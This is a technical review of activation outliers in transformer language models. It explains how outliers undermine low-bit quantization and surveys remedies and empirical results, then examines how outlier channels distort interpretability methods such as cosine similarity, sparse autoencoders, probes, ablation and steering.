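Quantization stores each number as the nearest point on a coarse grid, which saves memory and lets a chip use faster low-precision arithmetic. The simplest method, absolute-maximum (absmax) rounding, fits the grid to the largest value it has to cover. With $b$ bits, the numbers $x_i$ become

$$q_i = \text{round}\left(\frac{x_i}{\Delta}\right),\qquad \Delta = \frac{\max_i|x_i|}{2^{b-1}-1},$$

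and the computer stores the integers $q_i$ along with the step size $\Delta$.

If all values lie between −1 and 1, the 8-bit step is 1/127, or about 0.008, which gives 255 levels. A single channel with a value of 60 raises the step to 60/127, or about 0.47. Only five levels then remain for the ordinary values: −0.94, −0.47, 0, 0.47 and 0.94. With 4 bits the step is 60/7, or about 8.6, and every ordinary value rounds to zero.

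In a pre-norm model, quantization rounds the activations that enter a weight matrix after normalization, so the normalization gains can shrink or amplify an outlier before rounding.

### Why the outlier channel can't simply have its own scale

An obvious remedy would be a separate step size for each channel. The trouble is the way matrix multiplication works. Output $j$ for token $\alpha$ is a sum over channels,

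$$Y_{\alpha j} = \sum_{k=1}^d X_{\alpha k}W_{kj}.$$

Suppose each token has its own step $s_\alpha$ and each column of the weight matrix its own step $t_j$. With $q$ and $p$ for the rounded activations and weights,

$$Y_{\alpha j}\approx s_\alpha t_j\sum_{k=1}^d q_{\alpha k}\,p_{kj}.$$

The chip adds up products of small integers, which is fast, and multiplies the sum by the two steps once at the end. If each activation channel had its own step $c_k$, the steps could not be factored out of the sum, so the chip would have to rescale every product before adding it. This would cancel most of the benefit of integer arithmetic.

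Giving each token its own quantization scale works well against massive activations, because an extreme value at the first token then makes the grid coarser only for that token. It helps less with a persistent outlier dimension, which is large at nearly every token and so makes the grid coarser for all of them.

### Repairing a trained model

The methods that became standard between 2022 and 2024 handle this problem in different ways. *LLM.int8()* computes the outlier channels in 16 bits and everything else in 8, then adds the results. Since the models that Dettmers and colleagues studied had at most seven outlier dimensions, nearly all of the work stays in 8 bits, but the software has to identify the outlier channels and run two multiplications instead of one.

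*SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2023) moves part of the scale into the weights. It divides channel $k$ of the activations by a constant $c_k$ and multiplies the weights that read the channel by the same constant, which leaves the product unchanged. Moving BERT's gains into the next matrix follows the same principle. A common choice is

$$c_k = \sqrt{\frac{\max|X_k|}{\max|W_k|}},$$

which makes the largest activation and the largest weight of each channel equal. In a pre-norm model, the division can go into the preceding gain and costs nothing at run time.

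If no weight in the example exceeds 1, smoothing reduces the outlier from 60 to 7.7 and enlarges the weights that multiply it to at most 7.7. The 8-bit step falls from 0.47 to 0.06, which gives the ordinary activations 33 levels instead of five, although the grid for the weights becomes coarser. Smoothing helps much less at 4 bits, where the step is still 1.1 and the ordinary activations have just three levels.

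*QuaRot* removes the alignment by rotating the activations with a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries are all $\pm 1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ channels. In a stream of 1,024 channels, this rotation turns a single value of 60 into 1,024 values of size $60/\sqrt{1{,}024}\approx 1.9$. The ordinary values mix into a roughly Gaussian background, and the largest entry of the rotated vector is about 3.7. The 4-bit step drops from 8.6 to about 0.53, which is close to the 8-bit step without rotation.

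Rotating the residual stream adds no computation at run time, because the weight matrices can absorb the rotation. This doesn't work inside a feed-forward layer, where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so a rotation can't pass through it. *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) learns its rotations instead of using fixed ones. He and colleagues point out that both methods need extra computation during inference to apply some of their rotations, whereas an optimizer that avoids aligned outliers requires no change to the finished network.

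Current 4-bit hardware takes a fourth approach and gives each small block of numbers its own scale. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 channels. These scales sit inside the sum, but the chip applies only one for every 16 products, and recent chips have circuits for it. The 4-bit numbers can have magnitudes of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A block that contains the value 60 needs a scale of 10, so its smallest non-zero magnitude is 5, and everything below 2.5 rounds to zero. The outlier zeroes out the other 15 values in its block but doesn't affect the other 63 blocks in the vector. Because a persistent outlier stays in the same channel, it zeroes out the same 15 channels at nearly every token.

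### Low precision during training

In 2025 and 2026, researchers have increasingly trained models in low precision from the start. At 8 bits, floating-point formats avoid most of the outlier problem because their values are more closely spaced near zero. In the usual format for activations, neighbouring values just above 1 are 0.125 apart, whether or not the same vector contains an outlier of 60. In *µnit Scaling*, Narayan, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 to 13 billion parameters with 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in all hidden linear layers. They report the same quality as with higher precision and up to 33% faster training. Their method uses fixed scales and places the normalization at the end of each attention and feed-forward branch. The trained model can be used for 8-bit inference without a separate conversion that could reduce accuracy.

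Outliers still matter at 4 bits. Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked them through training. Until roughly step 5,400, the channels with large values kept changing. Later, the large values settled in a small, fixed set of channels, which the researchers call hot channels. Models with linear attention had lighter tails than ordinary transformers over whole matrices, but individual blocks still had high kurtosis. A matrix can therefore have moderate kurtosis overall and still cause problems for a block format.

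Their remedy corrects the rounding error of the hot channels. If $\Delta X$ and $\Delta W$ are the rounding errors of the activations and weights, the low-precision product is

$$(W+\Delta W)^\top(X+\Delta X) = W^\top X + W^\top\Delta X + \Delta W^\top X + \Delta W^\top\Delta X.$$

For the selected channels, the method adds columns that cancel the two middle terms and leave an error the size of the last one. If both rounding errors are 10%, the error falls from up to about 20% to about 1%. Like *LLM.int8()*, the method treats a few channels specially, but the added columns also use 4-bit arithmetic.

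In a linear-attention model of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens, Nvidia's 4-bit recipe ended with a loss 0.94% above that of 16-bit training. The new recipe, which also keeps some sensitive matrices in 16 bits, reduced the gap to 0.59%. Training was 8.6% slower than with Nvidia's recipe for this model and 12.9% slower for a 1.7-billion-parameter transformer. The gap grew to 0.73% without the Hadamard rotation, which the new recipe uses when computing gradients, and to 0.91% without 16-bit precision in the last four layers.

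The loss gap is better evidence than the accuracy scores that Dong and colleagues report alongside it. The 16-bit version of the 1.7-billion-parameter transformer averaged 32.1% on their tests, while the corrected 4-bit version averaged 38.5%. Lower precision is unlikely to improve a model this much, so something else probably differed between the runs.

### Int8 results for different optimizers and designs

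If training doesn't produce aligned outliers, even simple rounding should work. He et al. tested this by converting the weights and activations of their 125-million-parameter models to 8-bit integers after training. The table gives perplexity before and after the conversion. The ± values are standard deviations over three random samples of the text used to set the rounding range. Only the first row uses dropout, and the last three rows use the higher learning rate.

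| Setting | Pre-norm | Gated attention | Outlier Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, original settings | 16.00 → 63.4 ± 50.1 | 15.63 → 16.2 | 15.64 → 16.01 |
| Dropout removed | 15.53 → 105.9 ± 25.0 | 15.08 → 18.7 | 15.15 → 15.78 |
| Higher learning rate | 15.40 → 59.0 ± 10.7 | 14.99 → 17.04 | 14.96 → 15.60 |
| Larger $\varepsilon$ | 15.19 → 216.2 ± 87.5 | 14.78 → 15.54 | 14.89 → 15.62 |
| SOAP, original $\varepsilon$ | 14.80 → 16.43 ± 0.12 | 14.65 → 15.64 | 14.71 → 14.87 |

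The drop in 8-bit perplexity that the paper highlights, from 63.4 to 14.87, combines several changes. The fair comparison for SOAP is with AdamW on the pre-norm model, without dropout and at the higher learning rate, where 8-bit perplexity was 59.0 with AdamW and 16.43 with SOAP. The Outlier Protected block, which lacks the usual normalization layers, reached 15.60 with AdamW. Changing the architecture alone therefore gave a better 8-bit model than changing the optimizer alone. With both changes, rounding raised perplexity by 0.16.

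Fewer outliers don't guarantee lower perplexity after conversion. In the pre-norm model, a larger $\varepsilon$ lowered kurtosis by about a third, but perplexity after conversion rose from 59.0 to 216.2.

### GPT-2 and Llama models with OrthoAdam

Kaul and colleagues compared the standard combination of Adam and softmax with OrthoAdam, which runs Adam in random axes, and softmax-1, which lets attention heads ignore all tokens. All the models had a single-scale norm. Their finest 8-bit setting has a separate scale for each channel, while the coarsest has one scale for a whole matrix of inputs, weights or outputs. The 4-bit setting rounds only the weights, using one scale per channel and a grid shifted so that the smallest value falls on the grid's lowest point.

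| Model | Training | Full precision | 8-bit, finest | 8-bit, coarsest | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 130M | standard | 22.9 | 23.1 | 46.5 | 679.9 |
| GPT-2, 130M | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-2, 350M | standard | 16.4 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 118,507 |
| GPT-2, 350M | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| GPT-2, 1.4B | standard | 13.4 | 13.7 | 45.1 | 3,578 |
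| GPT-2, 1.4B | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.5 | 13.6 |
| Llama 2, 130M | standard | 17.4 | 17.7 | 43.6 | 21.5 |
| Llama 2, 130M | OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 17.3 | 17.4 | 20.9 | 19.7 |

With the finest scales, even the standard models lose little at 8 bits. The new method matters most when many values share one scale, because a massive activation at the first token then makes the grid coarser for every other token. Softmax-1 alone had removed much of the first token's excess in GPT-2, so it may account for much of the improvement. The experiment can't separate its effect from OrthoAdam's, because each pair of models differs in both.

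Outlier activations can damage a model even when only its weights have low precision, as in the 4-bit column, where activations are not rounded. An error in a weight is multiplied by the activation it acts on, so it changes the output 60 times as much when that activation is 60 as when it is 1. Large weights may add to the damage, because Kaul and colleagues found that the largest weights in their models acted on the outlier channels.

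These results concern the most basic rounding methods. They don't show that a model trained with the new method would still have an advantage over an ordinary model with rotation or smoothing.

### Larger models at 4 bits

Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a recipe from Park and colleagues that combines Muon with a single-scale norm and a projection of the embeddings, gives similar results in models of 1.4 billion parameters. After 4-bit quantization, their model averaged 35.7 over ten tests, against 26.5 for a model trained with Adam. The Adam model was slightly better in full precision, so the recipe seems to trade a little accuracy there for much better accuracy at 4 bits.

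Qiu and colleagues tested a larger model (24.6 billion parameters) in a more realistic setting. They rounded weights and activations to NVFP4, with and without SmoothQuant. All the versions in the table have gated attention, so none has prominent massive activations. Each score is an average over 11 tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual ability.

| Normalization | 16 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits with SmoothQuant |
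|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RMSNorm | 52.71 | 50.89 | 51.23 |
| PreAffine | 52.99 | 49.84 | 50.23 |
| GatedNorm | 54.79 | 53.43 | 53.56 |

A model with GatedNorm, which adds a learned gate after each normalization, scored higher at 4 bits than the ordinary model did at 16. Most of its lead over the ordinary model existed before quantization. Rounding to 4 bits lowered its score by 1.36 points and the ordinary model's by 1.82, a difference that shrank to a quarter of a point with SmoothQuant. The benefit was clearest on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in many languages, where 4-bit rounding without smoothing lowered the GatedNorm model's score by 2.9 points and the ordinary model's by 7.4.

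Quantization degraded PreAffine more than the ordinary model, even though PreAffine had halved the largest activation in the residual stream. Its extra multiplier recreates the large value inside the normalization layer, so the vectors entering the weight matrices are not necessarily easier to round when the stream's maximum is smaller.

### Weight decay, dropout and number format

In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training settings also affect how easily a model can be quantized. Stronger weight decay, less dropout, gradient clipping and training in bfloat16 instead of float16 all helped. Bfloat16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than float16 but has fewer significant digits. The researchers quantized models from 410 million to 52 billion parameters with little loss of performance, which is evidence against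 the view that outliers inevitably become a problem above 6.7 billion parameters.

Their result for dropout doesn't clearly hold in the models of He and colleagues, where removing dropout increased the loss from rounding from about 0.6 to 3.6 in the gated-attention model and probably increased it in the pre-norm model too. The evidence on weight decay is also mixed. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found much larger massive activations without weight decay, which fits the benefit that Ahmadian and colleagues report. But Dong and colleagues, citing earlier work, warn that weight decay during long training can align the two input matrices of a SwiGLU layer, which makes the layer amplify outliers more. A setting that reduces outliers in one model may not do so in another model or over a longer run.

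### Whether outlier measures predict the damage

He et al. conclude that kurtosis correlates strongly with the loss from rounding. Their 15 combinations of design and training settings support this, with a rank correlation of about 0.89 between average kurtosis and the increase in perplexity. Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between the four pre-norm models trained with AdamW and everything else. Among those four, the model with the highest kurtosis, 61.4, had the smallest increase in perplexity. Designs with similar kurtosis also differ greatly, since perplexity rose by about 47 for a pre-norm model with a kurtosis of 25.6 but by only 2 to 4 for gated-attention models with a kurtosis of 28.8.

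Kaul and colleagues' models are another counterexample. Their 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and Llama 2 models had similar kurtosis after standard training, but rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity by 657 in GPT-2 and by 4.1 in Llama 2.

The most direct challenge comes from Vlassis and colleagues, who compared models trained with six optimizers after rounding them to 4 bits. For each model size, they chose checkpoints with the same validation loss, so that differences after rounding would reflect robustness rather than the original model's quality. They used plain absmax rounding for the weights and inputs of all linear layers, with one scale per row. The table shows average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests for the models with 760 million parameters. The first and last columns come from complete training runs, so their checkpoints differ from those in the middle column.

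| Optimizer | Full precision | Rounded to 4 bits after training | Trained with 4-bit rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 63.9% | 59.2% | 62.2% |
| Muon | 64.6% | 50.0% | 62.3% |
| PSGD | 61.5% | 52.1% | 60.5% |
| Scion | 63.8% | 53.7% | 62.3% |
| Shampoo | 63.1% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| SOAP | 62.3% | 46.2% | 61.8% |

Rounding hurt Muon most and Shampoo least, even though their max-median ratios predicted the reverse, with Muon's the lowest and Shampoo's the highest. The gap was even wider at 1.5 billion parameters, where the rounded models' accuracy was 63.9% for Shampoo, 62.5% for AdamW and 47.8% for Muon. Kurtosis didn't predict the rounded models' accuracy either.

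To find out why, Vlassis and colleagues followed the error through the network. Let $h_\ell$ be the output of module $\ell$ in the original model and $h^q_\ell$ the same output in the rounded one. They split the relative squared error into three parts:

$$R_\ell = \frac{\|h^q_\ell-h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2} = A_\ell + B_\ell + C_\ell.$$

$A_\ell$ is the error that arrives from earlier modules, $B_\ell$ is the error from rounding in module $\ell$ itself, and $C_\ell$ is the interaction between them. In the 760-million-parameter models, $A_\ell$ made up nearly all of the total almost everywhere. The paper concludes that outlier measures fail because they describe only the new error in a single layer, not how errors accumulate.

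The dominance of $A_\ell$ doesn't show that local errors are unimportant, because $A_\ell$ would dominate even if every module passed errors on unchanged. If each module added an independent error of the same size, 95% of the error at the twentieth module would come from the 19 before it, and all of that would still have started as local rounding error.

The differences in how modules amplify errors are more informative. Vlassis and colleagues define the gain of a module as $A_\ell/R_{\ell-1}$, its inherited error relative to the total error one module earlier. This gain is unrelated to the gains of a normalization layer. In linear layers, models trained with Muon had the highest gain, and those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Rounding hardly changed the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The gain depended almost entirely on whether the matrix stretched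 the error more than the signal.

Muon's way of updating weights might explain its high gain, though the study doesn't test this. Suppose a matrix multiplies the signal's direction by 10 and all other directions by 1. An error in a random direction then shrinks almost tenfold relative to the signal. A matrix that multiplies all directions equally doesn't shrink the error relative to the signal. Muon gives all directions of an update equal strength, so its weight matrices may end up closer to this second kind.

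Vlassis and colleagues propose the error at the network's output as a better predictor, and it correlates strongly with accuracy. But computing it requires running the rounded model, so it measures the damage more than it forecasts it. It is useful for locating where errors grow, but less useful for choosing a training method in advance.

Their negative result is also narrower than it may seem, because they measured outliers only at the output of the last block. A model could have few outliers there but many at the inputs of earlier matrices, where rounding errors start. He and colleagues averaged kurtosis over all layers, and some of their models had outliers extreme enough to ruin 8-bit rounding. Both results can hold if extreme outliers reliably cause serious damage, but the damage in models with milder outliers depends more on how errors spread than on the outliers. A better test would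 measure the vectors that enter every rounded matrix, in models with equal loss.

The choice of optimizer matters much less if the model can adapt to rounding during training. In the last column of the table, all six optimizers are within 2.3 points of each other, compared with 13 points for rounding after training. QuEST, the training method in this column, also applies a Hadamard rotation before it rounds, so both the rotation and the adaptation may have narrowed the gap. At 1.5 billion parameters, the Muon model reached 67.1% with QuEST, about 19 points more than with plain rounding after training and 2.1 points below full precision.

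## Whether interpretability must respect the coordinate basis

Interpretability research tries to find out what a model's internal vectors represent and how the model uses them. Much of it looks for features, which are properties of the text that the model tracks, such as its language or sentiment. Researchers hold two views on whether this search should take account of channels, the individual coordinates of the vectors. One view is that the channels are an accident of training, and that researchers should look for features as directions and ignore the channels, because rotating the residual stream together with the weights leaves the model's function unchanged. The other view is that trained models do single out certain channels, and that methods that ignore this give wrong results.

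The two views are compatible. Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model with hardly any change in its loss, although its activations had heavy tails along its original coordinate axes. Training had given those axes special statistics that the function it computed did not depend on.

For any method, it helps to ask separately whether a large component's size distorts the result and whether the component's alignment with one channel matters.

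| Method | Depends on the stored axes? | Effect of a large component |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | No | Can outweigh all other directions |
| Sparse autoencoder | Only through its optimizer | Can dominate the reconstruction error |
| Linear probe with a penalty on squared weights | No | Is cheap for the probe to use |
| Dividing each channel by its standard deviation | Yes | Shrinks it only if it lies in a few channels |
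| Setting a channel to zero | Yes | Can rescale all the other channels |
| Adding a steering vector | No | Changes what a given strength means |

Most of these problems come from size, so rotating the activations doesn't solve them.

### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is a standard measure of how alike two token vectors are. Suppose two vectors with 1,024 channels both hold the value 100 in one channel and unrelated noise of unit variance in the rest. The shared channel contributes 10,000 to their dot product, and each vector has a squared length of about 11,023, so

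$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{10{,}000}{11{,}023} \approx 0.91.$$

The similarity is 0.91, but it would be close to 0 without the shared channel. A rotation that spread the large component over all 1,024 channels would leave the similarity at 0.91.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured this effect in four language models. They split the cosine similarity of vectors $u$ and $v$ into one term per channel, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, and averaged each term over 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. They then removed the channels with the largest terms and checked how well similarities computed from the remaining channels predicted the original ones. The last two columns of the table give the squared correlation. GloVe, an older set of word vectors that doesn't come from a transformer, serves as a comparison.

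| Model and layer | Average similarity | Share from the top channel | Squared correlation, 1 channel removed | Squared correlation, 3 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 11% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The last two columns matter more than the averages because they show that one to three channels largely determine which tokens look similar in these layers. A channel with the same value at every token would instead raise all similarities, with little effect on which pairs look more alike, and subtracting the average vector would remove it.

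Timkey and van Schijndel's correction standardizes each channel by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They tested it against four sets of human judgments of word similarity. Standardized vectors agreed better with these judgments in almost every layer of every model, except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone also helped in most models but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant channels vary widely. After standardization, the last layers did about as well as the middle ones, so they do retain the information about word meaning that earlier studies had concluded they lose.

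Standardization works here because the large components lie along the stored axes. If one of 1,024 channels has a standard deviation of 30 and the others 1, standardizing gives them all a standard deviation of 1. After a random rotation, every channel has a moderately raised standard deviation, and standardizing still leaves one direction with a standard deviation of about 18. An analyst who doesn't want to rely on this alignment can use PCA whitening, which finds the directions of greatest variance with principal component analysis (PCA) and rescales the data along them.

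### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few learned directions, each of which researchers hope will match one feature. It computes

$$\hat x = b + \sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j,\qquad f_j(x) = \max(0,\; w_j\cdot x + c_j),$$

and training minimizes the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$ while keeping most of the $f_j$ at zero. The error doesn't depend on the axes, but it does depend heavily on the largest components.

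Massive activations can make the usual score, the share of variance explained, misleading. If a text of 1,024 tokens contains one massive activation as extreme as the largest in LLaMA2-7B and everything else is Gaussian, that token accounts for about 95% of the variance. An autoencoder that reproduced only that token would therefore still explain about 95% of the variance. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports reconstruction both on all tokens and on only those whose vector length is below a cutoff. It also compares ways of preparing the data, including whitening, dividing each vector by its length, and leaving out training vectors more than ten times as long as the median. Some of these methods store extra numbers, such as each vector's length, to restore the original scale. The comparison counts those numbers along with the active features because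 they supply part of the reconstruction.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links persistent outlier dimensions to a different problem, dead features, which never become active. A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every vector has a constant component of 100 in one channel, plus noise of unit variance in each of 1,024 channels, and each $w_j$ starts as a random direction of length 1, with $c_j=0$. The constant then shifts the input to each feature by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 3, while the noise moves it by only about 1. Roughly a sixth of the features start out almost always inactive, and another sixth almost always active, whatever the token. The result would be the same if the constant component pointed in any other direction.

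Subtracting the average activation before training removes the shift. According to *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, researchers have done this inconsistently and without clearly explaining when it matters, and training cannot correct the shift in time if they skip this step. The paper also uses whitening to revive dead features in layers where a few directions carry most of the variance.

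A sparse autoencoder's features can improve even when its reconstruction score does not. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (Saraswatula and Klindt, 2025) compares autoencoders trained with and without whitening on SAEBench, a set of quality tests. Whitening clearly improved results on sparse probing, which measures how well a few features predict a known property of the text, but it slightly lowered explained variance, the reconstruction score.

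### Probes and task information

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. Rotating the activations doesn't change what an ordinary linear probe can predict, even with the usual penalty on squared weights, because rotating the weights to match doesn't change their length. But the penalty favours large components. A channel that varies by 50 can change the probe's score by 1 with a weight of 0.02, whereas a channel that varies by 1 needs a weight of 1. A probe may therefore rely on an outlier simply because it can do so with a small weight.

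Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, tried a much simpler probe that depends entirely on the axes. They fine-tuned eight small models on five binary GLUE tasks. For each model, they took the channel with the highest variance and chose the answer by whether its value was above or below a threshold. In GPT-2, this single channel gave an average accuracy of 79.7%, compared with 81.9% for the whole model. Accuracy fell further in BERT, from 83.6% to 69.4%, and in RoBERTa, from 88.2% to 71.2%. Results also varied by task. In Pythia-410M, one channel matched the full model's 91.4% on QNLI but reached only 47.7%, which is below chance, on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

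This shows that an outlier channel can carry information about the input, but it is weaker evidence about outliers in pre-trained models. Fine-tuning on a two-way task pushes the two classes apart, which adds variance to any channel that helps separate them. Rudman and colleagues found that channels with more variance were generally better classifiers, as expected if the label itself creates much of the variance. In BERT, the fifth-largest outlier did almost as well on QNLI as the full model, although the largest did not. But GPT-2's three largest outliers were the same before and after fine-tuning, so the label did not make those channels outliers. Repeating the test along random directions would help. If many of them classified equally well, the label would be spread through the stream rather than stored specially in the outlier channel.

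### Ablation and frequent words

Ablation means removing part of a network and observing what changes. Setting an outlier channel to zero before a normalization also enlarges the normalized values of all the other channels, by a factor of about 3.3 in the example with an outlier of 100 and ordinary values near 1. A drop in performance could then come from this change of scale rather than from the loss of information in the channel. Replacing the outlier with the channel's average value avoids most of the rescaling.

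Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed channels by setting their gains and biases in a normalization layer to zero, which takes effect after the layer divides by the standard deviation. They found that the channels that dominate cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly affect the models' predictions. The mismatch between channels' influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller in BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues severely damaged BERT by disabling two channels, but they did so in every layer at once, so the two results are compatible.

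*Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) studied the last layer of eight larger models. It counted a channel as an outlier if its median value over 50,000 texts ranked among the top 1% of all absolute values in the layer. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly and how many different tokens it predicted.

| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without outliers | Accuracy with outliers only | Different tokens, full model | Different tokens without outliers |
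|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% | 8,317 | 13,320 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% | 8,229 | 8,539 |
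| Stable LM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random channels never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outliers bias predictions toward common words. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the 36 outliers of Pythia-12B, the model most often predicted "the" and "a".

To see how this works, they split the score of each token $t$ into two sums,

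$$z_t = \sum_{k\in\text{outliers}} x_k U_{tk} \;+\; \sum_{k\notin\text{outliers}} x_k U_{tk},$$

where $x$ is the last-layer vector and $U$ the unembedding matrix. For common words in Pythia-12B, the 36 outliers contributed about as much as the other 5,084 channels together. They did so even when a common word was wrong. In texts where the model correctly or incorrectly predicted "States", the outliers still raised the score of "the" by roughly 5, and "States" won only because the other channels favoured it more strongly. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant term, and that the rest of the network learns to overrule it when the context calls for a rarer word.

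Not all models show this behaviour. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions nearly cancel, and removing them has little effect. Stable LM's outliers matter for accuracy but favour no clear set of words. Puccetti and colleagues found that BERT tended to predict more frequent words after they removed its outliers, which suggests the opposite effect. However, BERT has a different training task, and the two studies selected outliers differently.

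Most of these last-layer outlier dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers. The final normalization's gains and biases help enlarge many of them, so they may have a different origin from the persistent outliers in the middle of the network.

The claim that outlier channels are artifacts with no dependence on the input is therefore only partly right. It fits massive activations best, because replacing those with their averages left LLaMA2-7B's performance unchanged. In Pythia-12B, the values of some outliers correlate with the frequency of the predicted word, so they are not perfectly constant. Even a constant, which carries no information about the current text, can be useful, as the preference for frequent words shows. Replacing a channel with its average tests whether it carries information, while setting it to zero mostly tests whether the network needs it.

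### Steering

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. A common way to find this vector is to subtract the average activation on one set of examples from the average on a contrasting set. The subtraction cancels an outlier that is constant across examples, but one that varies can add a lot of noise when the sets are small. With 20 examples in each set, a channel with a standard deviation of 50 adds a random error of about 16 to the steering vector. In a stream of 1,024 channels, the other 1,023, each with unit variance, together add an error of only about 10. Sampling noise alone could therefore make much of the vector point along the outlier channel.

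Outliers also affect the strength of an intervention. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the strength as a fraction of each token's vector length, and *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports it relative to the typical scale of the stream in that layer. These conventions make layers and models easier to compare, but an outlier can inflate the reference length. In the example with one channel at 100, the whole vector has length 105 and its ordinary part has length 32. A steering vector at 10% of the total length is 33% as long as the ordinary part, compared with 10% in a model without the outlier. Reporting both ratios would show how much of the difference between two models comes from their outliers.

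This arithmetic doesn't predict how much the model's behaviour will change. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, an undated research note, points out that each layer adds its output to the stream but computes that output with nonlinear functions, including normalization. Adding a vector at one layer therefore doesn't produce a simple, predictable change at later layers. The note concludes that researchers should judge steering by its results rather than justify it by the architecture.

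### What folding the gains changes

Interpretability software often folds the normalization gains of pre-norm models into the next weight matrices. The RMSNorm then treats all axes alike, but any outliers in the residual stream remain, and the gains now scale the weights. If a channel had a gain of 0.004, its row in the folded matrix is 250 times smaller than before.

Folding can even make an outlier more visible. In the earlier example of vectors with a shared value of 100, suppose the next normalization has a gain of 0.006 on the outlier channel and 1 on the others. Before folding, the outlier channel of the normalized vectors has a value of only about 0.18, and two unrelated vectors have a cosine similarity near 0. After folding, the channel's value is about 30 and the similarity is 0.91, although the model computes the same function. A claim about the similarity or kurtosis of normalized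 activations is therefore incomplete without specifying whether they include the gain.

### Comparing separately trained models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* claims that copies of a model trained from different random seeds differ by an arbitrary rotation, as they should if the axes meant nothing. If the axes were fully privileged, the copies might instead share the same features in a different order of channels. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, Jordan McCann, and doesn't have the standing of the papers by Timkey, Rudman, Macocco and their co-authors.

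McCann collected activations $A_0$ and $A_N$ from two copies of Pythia-70m on the same text and found the orthogonal matrix that best matches them,

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I}\|A_N O - A_0\|_F.$$

An autoencoder trained on one copy failed on the others from the third layer onwards, where its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average vector. After McCann applied $R$, the rotation fitted by the Procrustes method, to the activations, the same autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of the variance. The eigenvalues of $R$ were statistically indistinguishable from those of a uniformly random rotation.

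McCann also checked whether $R$ only reorders the channels. The distance from $R$ to the nearest permutation was 29.6, about what a random rotation would give and only slightly below its distance of 32.0 from the identity. Most of what these models represent therefore doesn't seem to have a channel of its own. A few outlier channels could still be exceptions, since four one-to-one matches among the 512 channels would lower the distance to the nearest permutation by only about 0.1. Pythia-70m is also poorly suited to studying the effects of outliers, since Rudman and colleagues found just four outlier dimensions in fine-tuned copies of it.

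High explained variance doesn't show that the autoencoder recovers the same features. In McCann's smaller test model, an autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance as the activations. Comparing individual features is a stricter test, and their activity in two copies of Pythia-70m had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after the rotation. The Procrustes method can also produce a random-looking matrix when the directions being matched are largely unrelated, so fitting $R$ to unrelated activations would be a useful control.

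One result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the copies and found that their output directions $d_j$ matched closely even without applying $R$, with an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. In 512 dimensions, the best match among about 4,000 unrelated random directions would have a cosine below 0.2. McCann argues that the output directions agree while the input side reads from a rotated frame. But both sides work on the same residual stream, so a random rotation should affect both. The autoencoders may have started from the same random weights, with many of their output directions barely moving during training. Retraining them from different starting weights would settle this.

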